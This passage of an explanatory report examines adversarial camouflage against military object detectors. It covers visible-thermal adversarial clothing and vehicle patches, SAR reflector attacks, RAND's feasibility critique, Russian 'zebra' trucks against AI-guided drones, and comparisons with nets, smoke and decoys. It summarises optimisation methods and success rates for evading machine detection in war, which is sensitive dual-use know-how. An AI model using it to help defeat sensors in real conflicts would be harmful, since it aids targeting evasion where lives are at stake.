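If a detection by either sensor is enough to flag a vehicle, the system misses 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of vehicles. Requiring both sensors to agree helps the camouflage user, who then needs to fool only one of them.

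False alarms matter more when vehicles are rare. If 10 of 10,000 images show a vehicle, the thermal camera alone would find 8 vehicles on average and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Adding the colour camera would yield another 0.8 detections on average and about 450 more false alarms.

The 12% also depends on the misses being independent. Trees, long range and fog can defeat both cameras at once. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, then:

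missed by both = *a* × *b* + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

A correlation of only 0.2 between the two cameras' misses raises the share of vehicles that both miss from 12% to about 16%. At worst, the colour camera misses every vehicle that the thermal camera misses. The pair then misses 20%, and the colour camera adds only false alarms.

The drone study's figures suggest that its cameras' detections are not largely independent, although the study describes them that way. Alone, the cameras missed 38%, 41% and 48% of the vehicles. If those misses were independent, only about 8% of vehicles would escape all three. When the researchers pooled the boxes and removed very few duplicates, the system still missed 29%. Some of those vehicles may have been detected but counted as missed because their boxes were misplaced during alignment, since small errors matter with such small targets. When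 the researchers stopped enlarging small boxes to allow for this, the full system's score fell from 0.827 to 0.260.

### Patterns that attack visible and thermal detectors together

Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that researchers should measure robustness on combined sensors rather than on each one separately. Several groups have designed patterns to defeat combined sensors, mostly to hide people. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) claims to be the first to physically evade both visible-light and infrared detectors. Its method adjusts one patch while checking the scores of both detectors, so that neither score falls at the expense of the other. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) describes a simpler construction, a printed poster with a cold patch fixed to the back. A search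 program optimises the two layers separately, without access to the detectors' parameters. Both papers report physical tests.

The most thorough test is of clothing. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, credit the first design to a board of small bulbs combined with printed paper. Their own shirt and trousers consist of squares 25 mm wide. Each square is either printed fabric, which lets body heat through, or aluminium film, which looks cold:

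square = *p* × (printed colour, body heat) + (1 − *p*) × (foil colour, foil heat)

Here *p* is 1 for fabric and 0 for foil. Gradient descent can't directly adjust a choice between two materials, so *p* may take values in between during training. At each step, the computer picks about 70% of the squares at random, rounds their *p* to 0 or 1 and adjusts their colours. In the other squares, it keeps the colours fixed and adjusts *p*. The separation matters because a square that becomes foil loses its printed colour. Without the random switching, the attack's success rate in digital tests against the visible-light YOLOv11 detector fell from 98.8% to 48.2%.

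For the physical test, five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, 2 to 15 metres from a phone and a thermal camera. The team collected 5,220 pairs of images, and the table shows how often the detectors missed the wearer.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Middle fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
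| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The random pattern did nothing, so the effect comes from the computed layout. Merging the sensors did not protect against an attacker with full access to the detector. The last two rows don't show how often a wearer would evade both YOLOv11 detectors if either could raise an alarm. Based on the two rates, that share could be anywhere from 26% to 61%, and would be 39% if the misses were independent.

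Separate detectors did offer some protection when the designer had prepared for another system. The next table gives success rates in digital tests.

| Pattern computed on | Early fusion | Middle fusion | Late fusion | Separate YOLOv11 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 100.0% | 99.0% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| Middle fusion | 81.8% | 100.0% | 39.0% | 0.4% |
| Late fusion | 92.8% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
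| Separate YOLOv11 detectors | 61.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 98.4% |
| All four | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 96.2% |

Much of this resistance may come from YOLOv11 itself, since keeping the detectors separate doesn't fully explain it. The same patterns fooled another separate pair, based on Deformable DETR, in 49% to 92% of cases. A pattern computed on all four systems fooled the Deformable DETR pair 99% of the time, although Zhu and colleagues hadn't used that pair in training.

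The nearest equivalent for vehicles is the sun-heated roof board that Long and colleagues filmed from drones. When they removed the network that predicts how each colour will look in the thermal image, the attack's success rate in digital tests against YOLOv5 fell from 69% to 41% in visible images and from 74% to 21% in thermal images.

The paper's main results give one success rate per detector, which appears to be the average of the visible-light and thermal rates rather than the share of cars hidden from both cameras. For YOLOv5 on the paper's own drone images, the rate is 71.5%, exactly halfway between 69.2% in visible light and 73.8% in thermal, and the YOLOv8 figures fit the same pattern. An alarm triggered by either camera would miss fewer cars. With YOLOv5, it would miss between 43% and 69% of them, or 51% if the two cameras' misses were independent.

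Huang and colleagues, who combined materials of different emissivity, report better results than Long and colleagues, but only in simulation. Their patch succeeded against YOLOv5 in 64% of visible images and 77% of thermal ones. Their figures for the older methods match those of Long and colleagues to the decimal place on every detector the two papers share, which suggests that Huang and colleagues copied these figures. If so, each group tested its patch on its own fine-tuned copies of the detectors, and small differences between the two patches' results mean little.

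No published test seems to have measured how often a full-size vehicle with a camouflage pattern evaded detection by both cameras at the same time.

### Reflectors against radar recognition

An attack on SAR has to change the radio echoes. The usual tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles like the corner of a box. Radar waves bounce off the plates and go back the way they came, so even a small reflector produces a bright spot in the image.

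Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated reflectors 30 cm across on and around military vehicles. They used real radar images of ten vehicle types that American agencies collected in the 1990s, and added the calculated echoes to them. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knows the direction the radar will look from. Lemeire and colleagues instead searched for one layout that works from all directions:

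maximise over layouts: average over viewing angles of the classifier's error on (vehicle image + reflector echoes)

Each reflector covers about a quarter of a circle, so four can cover every direction. Only 13 numbers define the layout: two coordinates and a tilt for each reflector, plus one compass direction shared by all four. A genetic algorithm searched for the best values.

The classifier identified the vehicles with 99.6% accuracy without reflectors. With four reflectors in the computed positions, it mislabelled 69.1% of the images it had got right. When the researchers chose the positions and tilts at random, it mislabelled 7.4%, so adding bright spots isn't enough. The error rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. A single reflector could raise it to 99.2% if the attacker knew the viewing angle exactly, but only to 47.3% with an uncertainty of 45 degrees.

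These attacks change the vehicle's label without hiding the vehicle. The program had to choose among ten vehicle types, and a tank that it mistakes for a truck is still on the analyst's list. The reflectors also make the place brighter, which may draw attention to it. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes a patch that targets detection itself by weakening part of the image. The patch is intended to be compatible with electronic jamming.

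Other studies have found smaller effects or restricted where reflecting points can be placed. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) reports that three added points fooled classifiers 26% of the time on average, and 35% with an improved method. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) allows such points only on the vehicle, because a reflector in the radar's shadow would receive no signal to return.

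According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has built any of this and tested it with an airborne radar. Their simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, and it doesn't account for the vehicle blocking a reflector from view. The crew would also have to place each reflector precisely, sometimes where it might obstruct a hatch or a sight, and set up the ones on the ground again whenever the vehicle moved.

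A truck could in principle carry both reflectors and a painted pattern, but no one appears to have tried it. The designer would have to make sure the reflectors' metal plates didn't spoil the pattern for the camera.

### Cost, resolution and timing

Additional sensors help only if they are present, detailed enough and pointed at the right place. Hyperspectral satellites such as Germany's EnMAP record pixels 30 metres wide. A car covers about 8 of the 900 square metres in each pixel, so its paint contributes less than 1% of the signal. The thermal pixels of the American Landsat satellites are 100 metres wide. These instruments can map crops or find a hot factory, but they can't reveal a car that a colour detector has missed.

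Drones fly much closer than satellites, but recording more spectral bands still reduces spatial detail. The spectral camera in the Fuzhou study divides its pixels among 25 bands. According to its published specifications, each band samples the ground about every 17 cm from 100 metres away, compared with about 6 cm for the thermal camera.

Satellites also pass at different times. If a satellite with a colour camera passes at 10:30 and a radar satellite at 18:00, a truck that leaves at noon appears in only one of the images. More satellites shorten the gap between passes. Lemeire and colleagues counted 48 radar satellites operated by ICEYE and seven by Capella Space in June 2025. But an alarm that requires detections from two sensors works reliably only on things that stay in place, unless both sensors are on the same aircraft.

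Cheap attack drones may carry only a colour camera. If software does the searching or the final steering, a visible pattern could still work against them, whatever sensors the army has elsewhere. Suppose, as an invented example, that such a drone costs $500 and a thermal camera adds $500, so $50,000 buys 100 drones with one camera or 50 with two. With the miss rates used above, the 100 one-camera drones would detect a patterned truck 40 times and the 50 two-camera drones 44 times. If the colour camera misses only 10% of ordinary trucks, the one-camera drones would detect those 90 times and the two-camera drones 49 times. On these figures, the second camera is worth buying only if more than about nine trucks in ten carry the pattern. The comparison changes at night, when the colour camera may record almost nothing.

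## What are armed forces doing with it, and how does it compare with nets and decoys?

Defence laboratories have published research on adversarial camouflage for years, but no army has publicly shown that it uses a computed pattern in war. The closest case is Russian supply trucks with bold black and white stripes, photographs of which began to circulate in late May 2026. Russia had already laid tyres on the wings of its bombers, apparently also to confuse recognition software. Both measures are cheap, improvised alternatives to older ways of protecting a vehicle, such as nets, smoke and dummy targets.

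### What defence laboratories have published

Richard den Hollander of TNO, the Dutch research organisation, worked on the 2020 patches for parked aircraft and on the overlays that van Lier and colleagues added to films of tanks. TNO (2021) describes a wider deception programme for the Dutch defence ministry, which tests methods in models, in laboratories and in the field, and includes work on combining physical and psychological tricks. TNO also planned to support a European project on camouflage nets. TNO's *ACROSS* describes a newer project on adaptive camouflage, which covers radar and thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones. Duijnhouwer worked with TNO on simulations that let a designer vary a pattern's features systematically.

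In Germany, Fraunhofer researchers developed the splinter patterns in fixed military colours. Belgium's Royal Military Academy has a project called *AI-Resistant Camouflage*, whose researchers include Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems. One of the project's papers, *Vision transformers* (2025), reports that patches computed on convolutional networks also work on transformers. How well a transformer resists them depends strongly on how it was first trained and on how much data.

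American researchers have worked at least as much on defending detectors as on hiding from them. The Army Research Laboratory helped develop the software that repaints vehicles to match their surroundings. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues mention military camouflage as a possible use in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks*, but they mainly wanted to test how well detectors withstand attack. For *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra of the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center altered 1:35 plastic models of the Bradley fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier, photographed them with a smartphone and ran a neural network on the pictures. They wanted analysts to understand such networks well enough to trust them with life-or-death decisions. IQT, a non-profit investor serving American intelligence agencies, published Van Etten's work on detecting patches.

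In China, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology made the thermal patch that changes its emissivity. By contrast, *CPD-UAV* (2026), from the Engineering University of PAP (the People's Armed Police), is a collection of drone images for training detectors to find people who blend into their surroundings. The Australian roof patches came from a civilian university, and there seems to be no comparable published programme in Britain.

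None of these studies put a computed pattern on a full-size military vehicle. Secret work may have gone further, since an army that published a working pattern would let its opponents train their detectors on it.

### RAND's case that the threat is overstated

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, made the most detailed public case that armies have little to fear from these patterns. In their scenario, American forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. Software screens the data because people can look at only a small part of it, and analysts check whatever the software flags.

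The enemy first has to learn something about that software. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by attacking a simple classifier of tiny photographs. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker had a full copy, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. Secrecy therefore gave little protection, although an attacker without the training data has to collect and label a substitute. But the attack changed every pixel of the image, which is impossible with paint.

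The RAND researchers' physical test went much worse for the attacker. With full access to three detectors, they computed patches that reduced detection to almost nothing in digital tests. They then printed the patches and filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. This appears to be the desert trial that Hartnett and colleagues also reported, calling the printed patches entirely ineffective. The RAND account describes a small effect. At 100 feet, the detectors split the Jeep into two objects, so an analyst would still have seen boxes on it. Above about 100 feet, the camera no longer recorded the patterns clearly and the effect disappeared.

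Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pattern meant to work against high-flying aircraft would have to be at least as big as a football field, so it could protect only things that rarely move. The size needed depends heavily on the camera. With the same lens, a 1-metre-wide patch that works at 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide at 25,000 feet. But surveillance aircraft carry much longer lenses than small drones, and a lens 250 times as long would record the same detail from 25,000 feet. The 100-foot limit isn't general either, because the Adelaide roof patches lowered detection scores from 130 and 200 feet.

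Their argument from video has a similar weakness. Even if a pattern beats the detector in 99% of frames, they calculate, the detector will find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds:

average time between detections = 1 ÷ (30 frames per second × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes independent errors, but in real video misses and detections tend to come in runs. If each result lasted a full second, the detector would still find the vehicle in 1% of frames, but those frames would be grouped into one second in every 100, so tracking software would have much more trouble following it.

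RAND's best-known conclusion is that older methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than adversarial attacks. The measurements supporting this come from sound recordings, not vehicles. A program that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on untouched recordings, 70% after a computed attack, 56% with added static and 32% with a reduced sampling rate. Zhang and colleagues at RAND didn't compare a patch with a camouflage net, and they left decoys for future work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference.

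For radar, adding a simulated reflector about 30 cm wide at the centre of each vehicle cut the detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining restored it to 56%. The researchers expect retraining to work against other attacks too, once someone notices them. A software update might take days or weeks to develop and hours to install, but the time needed to notice an attack is much less predictable.

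They also recommend combining sensors, but warn against a simple majority vote. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds, each time discarding the record of her earlier movements. They recommend software that keeps tracking an object when its label changes.

Later assessments have mostly agreed, and they emphasise hacking. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND study and argues that breaking into an AI system is often more practical than a mathematical attack, for anyone who can get access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Cyber defence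 does not protect against camouflage painted on a vehicle, though the claim may be true of attacks on data and software.

RAND's scenario also differs from the war in Ukraine, where the camera is often on a cheap drone that flies up to its target. Suppose such a camera records 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view. At 300 metres, a truck 8 metres long covers about 30 pixels and a stripe 30 cm wide covers one. At 50 metres, the truck covers about 180 pixels and the stripe nearly seven. That is plenty for a pattern to affect the detector, but the drone has usually found its target by then.

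### Russia's striped trucks

Russia has started repainting its trucks in response to heavy losses. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) says that Ukraine has used partly autonomous drones on a large scale since late 2025 against Russian convoys far behind the front. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv's Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* reports that dozens of trucks, fuel tankers and military vehicles were destroyed on the southern highways to Crimea. *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), from the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97, reports that an open-source analysis group counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May.

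One of the drones is the American-made Hornet. According to RFE/RL, it reportedly costs $6,000, and software may flag possible targets before an operator picks one. The drone then flies into the target without further steering.

Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes the photographs, which show Ural and KAMAZ trucks in at least two designs, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covers most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres, which many of the computed car patterns left bare. Newdick couldn't tell whether the crews had painted white over black or over the usual dark green.

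*"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), from the Russian outlet www1.ru, claims that the striped scheme was adapted to the Hornet's optical system. If so, someone may have tested it against similar software, but the article gives no evidence of such a test. Nothing in the photographs suggests that anyone used a detector to compute the stripes, which adversarial camouflage in the strict sense requires.

The stripes could still work. De Cubber told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate labels with the colours, patterns and textures in its training images, so stripes missing from those images should affect its performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, calls such trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble anything the software learned from. De Cubber adds that military detectors have to be narrow, so that one trained on military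 buses doesn't apply the same label to school buses. This narrowness protects civilians, but it probably also makes the detector easier to throw off with unusual paint.

The effect of unfamiliar paint is harder to predict than that of a computed pattern. A detector's score for a truck unlike any in its training data may fall a lot, a little or not at all, whereas the designer of a computed pattern has at least measured the fall on one detector. The best available guide to how the stripes would perform may be the random texture that Suryanto and colleagues used as a control. It lowered every detector's score, but many of the simulated cars were still detected.

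Some Russian commentators also doubted the camouflage. Charter 97 quotes one pro-war channel saying the stripes would help only if the truck drove in a herd of zebras. The channel also reported that the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok easily recognised the truck and identified the camouflage. This is weak evidence about drones, because a chatbot runs on large servers and can spend longer processing a photograph, while a drone needs a small, fast program and may have only a distant view from above.

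The stripes may also fail against thermal cameras and human operators. Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, points out in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that stripes offer very little protection if the thermal camera detects the truck. Newdick thinks the paint makes sense only where no person is likely to be watching, because it makes trucks far more conspicuous. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops battlefield technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. If so, an operator can still choose a truck that the stripes have hidden from the software. The stripes might even help the drone on its final approach, because tracking software follows sharp edges easily.

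Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine would need to retrain its software on thousands of images of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the pattern. The swirling design may be an early example of such a change. Brave1's spokesman said that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but gave no details.

Newdick suggests that Ukraine could go further and train its drones to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. Such a mistake could kill people on a highway that civilians also use.

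*Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, published by Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory in July 2026, explains why the stripes might work but still gives no figures on whether they have. Neither side seems to have published what share of striped and plain trucks drones hit. If drones hit 5% of plain trucks in a month and stripes halved that rate, even a study with access to both armies' records would have to follow about 900 trucks of each kind for a month to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The comparison would also mislead if the striped trucks took safer roads or drove more often at night.

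### Tyres on bombers and aircraft painted on concrete

Tyres appeared on Russian bombers and strike aircraft in about August 2023. A satellite image from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS at Engels air base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. *The War Zone* suggested early on that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target. Tyres break up the smooth shape of the wing, so the two pictures match less well.

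In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when tyres are placed on an aircraft's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore called this a "classic unclassified example" of a problem for AI.

Newdick takes this as confirming the tyres' purpose. Moore was in a good position to know, but the quoted remark is about computer vision in general. In it, Moore doesn't say how many models failed, whether they included the software in any Ukrainian weapon, or whether a missile ever missed because of tyres. As with the stripes, there is no sign that anyone computed where to put the tyres.

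Russia has also painted simple decoys, outlines of aircraft and submarines, at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL. A painted aircraft may pass for a real one in a single image taken from straight above, but it has no height, casts no shadow and doesn't reflect radar as metal does. An analyst with images from two different times of day could identify it by the missing shadow alone.

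### Nets, smoke and decoys

A modern camouflage net works against several sensors. Its colours match foliage in visible and near-infrared light, coatings reduce its thermal contrast with the background, and conductive fibres can scatter or absorb radar waves. It also hides the vehicle from people, and it doesn't depend on the weaknesses of one detector. But a crew has to put it up and take it down, and a hot engine underneath can warm it.

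Published field measurements are rare. In a pilot study, *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness*, researchers at the Czech University of Defence camouflaged mortars, ammunition and other items in several ways, then tried to find them with ground-based reconnaissance equipment. Such trials are closer to real use than tests of a printed patch on a toy car, although a drone would see a net from above rather than from the side.

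Some nets in Ukraine serve as physical barriers rather than camouflage. They catch small drones before they reach a vehicle, so they can work even when the operator sees the target clearly. In July 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) relayed a Ukrainian official's statement that crews were hanging these anti-drone nets along major roads.

Smoke hides a vehicle from people and detectors alike, but only at wavelengths that it blocks:

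share of light that gets through = e^(−*k* × *m*)

Here *m* is the mass of smoke in the line of sight, in grams per square metre, and *k* measures how strongly the smoke blocks a given wavelength. In an invented example, *k* is 3 for visible light and 0.3 for thermal radiation. With 1 gram per square metre, 5% of the visible light and 74% of the thermal radiation get through. The crew would need ten times as much smoke to block the thermal camera equally well. Special smokes containing metal or graphite flakes are better at blocking thermal cameras. Most smoke has little effect on radar. Wind usually clears a cloud within minutes, and the cloud shows that something is there. Russian forces have often used smoke around the Crimean Bridge during attacks, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the air defences.

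The most striking battlefield claims are about decoys. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. An American diplomat remarked that Russia had claimed to hit more launchers than the United States had sent. Decoys could explain this, but so could Russian exaggeration, and Ukraine also had reasons to advertise a success.

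Damage counts from the air were already in dispute after the 1999 Kosovo war, in which Serbian forces used many dummy vehicles. NATO counted 93 successful strikes on tanks, while an unpublished US Air Force survey found 14 destroyed tanks, according to press reports. Decoys could explain only part of the difference, since the two figures don't measure the same thing.

The price of a decoy varies with how many sensors it has to fool. It can carry heaters for thermal cameras and reflective material for radar. In 2023 the Czech company Inflatech quoted between $10,000 and $100,000 each for its inflatable copies of tanks and launchers. A wooden copy can cost far less. The attacker's drone is used up whether it hits a decoy or a truck, so losing a $10,000 decoy is worthwhile if it saves a truck worth more than that.

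The table compares the options. The entries on cost and durability are rough judgements, except for the prices quoted above.

| Measure | People | Visible-light detectors | Thermal cameras | Radar | Cost | Durability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-painted stripes | Very conspicuous | Possible effect, unmeasured | Little effect | None | Very low | Until the enemy retrains or the paint wears off | Photographs and expert opinion |
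| Computed visible pattern | Usually conspicuous | Often strong on the intended detector, uncertain on others | Little effect | None | Low to moderate | Until the detector changes or the print is damaged | Laboratory tests and a few full-size trials |
| Tyres on aircraft | Aircraft still recognisable | Reported difficulty, no figures | Unclear | Probably little | Very low | Long, but crews must remove them before flight | Satellite images and one official's remark |
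| Multispectral net | Hides a parked vehicle | Hides the vehicle's features | Reduces contrast if it suits the background | Can weaken the echo | Moderate | Many uses, if undamaged | Long military use, few published figures |
| Smoke | Hides the vehicle briefly | Hides the vehicle briefly | Depends on the smoke | Usually little | Low per use | Minutes | Long military use, results hard to isolate |
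| Inflatable or wooden decoy | Draws attention if convincing | Adds a false target | Needs heating | Needs metal or reflectors | Low to $100,000 | Until hit, damaged or recognised | Claims by the warring sides |
| Painted silhouette | Convincing only from above | May add a false target | Weak | None | Very low | Until the paint fades or an analyst recognises it | Images of the paintings, no confirmed diversions |

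### Ten trucks and five strikes

This example uses invented numbers to compare hiding with deception. A detector has a 90% chance of finding each of ten parked trucks. The attacker has five drones, and each destroys one detected object, picked at random from those not yet hit. Nobody checks the targets first.

Without protection, the drones destroy five trucks. With a pattern that cuts the chance of detection to 30%, the detector finds three trucks on average. The drones destroy slightly fewer, about 2.9, because the detector sometimes finds more than five trucks and the attacker runs out of drones. If the army instead adds ten decoys that look exactly like the trucks, on average half of the detected objects are fake and the drones destroy 2.5 trucks. The table also gives the results for smaller and larger attacks.

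| Protection | Two strikes | Five strikes | Ten strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Pattern, 30% detection | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Ten decoys | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Pattern and decoys | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Decoys protect trucks better than the pattern does in attacks of fewer than about six strikes, and less well in larger ones. Each decoy uses up a drone, so the number of decoys limits their benefit, and they help less as more drones arrive. If the pattern keeps the detector from ever finding a truck, that truck stays safe however many drones there are.

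The ranking at five strikes also depends on how good each measure is. If the attacker can recognise and ignore more than three of the ten decoys, the pattern saves more trucks than the decoys do. A stronger pattern that cut detection to 25% would roughly match perfect decoys. The 30% figure applies to a single search. If a second drone searched the area with an independent chance of finding each truck, the detector would find each patterned truck 51% of the time, and five strikes would destroy 4.4 trucks. In practice the second search would probably add less, because a detector that misses a patterned truck once is likely to miss it again from a similar angle.

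Human checking could change the result in either direction. Operators who check each flagged object might reject a crude dummy, and those who also check unflagged images would easily spot a striped truck. Software can also learn to recognise decoys. Zhang and colleagues point out that decoys give the other side false alarms to train on.

Paint, if it works, is cheaper than decoys for each truck saved. Suppose that painting a truck costs $200 and a decoy costs $10,000. Painting all ten trucks costs $2,000 and saves 2.1 of them, or about $1,000 per truck saved. Ten decoys cost $100,000, but the five strikes destroy only 2.5 of them on average, so each truck saved costs $10,000 in lost decoys if the army can reuse the rest. The estimate for paint is less certain than the one for decoys, because nobody has shown that stripes, or any computed pattern, cut a military drone's detection rate from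 90% to 30%.

The trucks in the example are also parked. The Hornets target vehicles on highways, where an inflatable truck parked at the roadside would be a poor substitute for one in a moving convoy. Paint stays on a truck as it drives, while nets and decoys are more useful at the depots where it loads and unloads.
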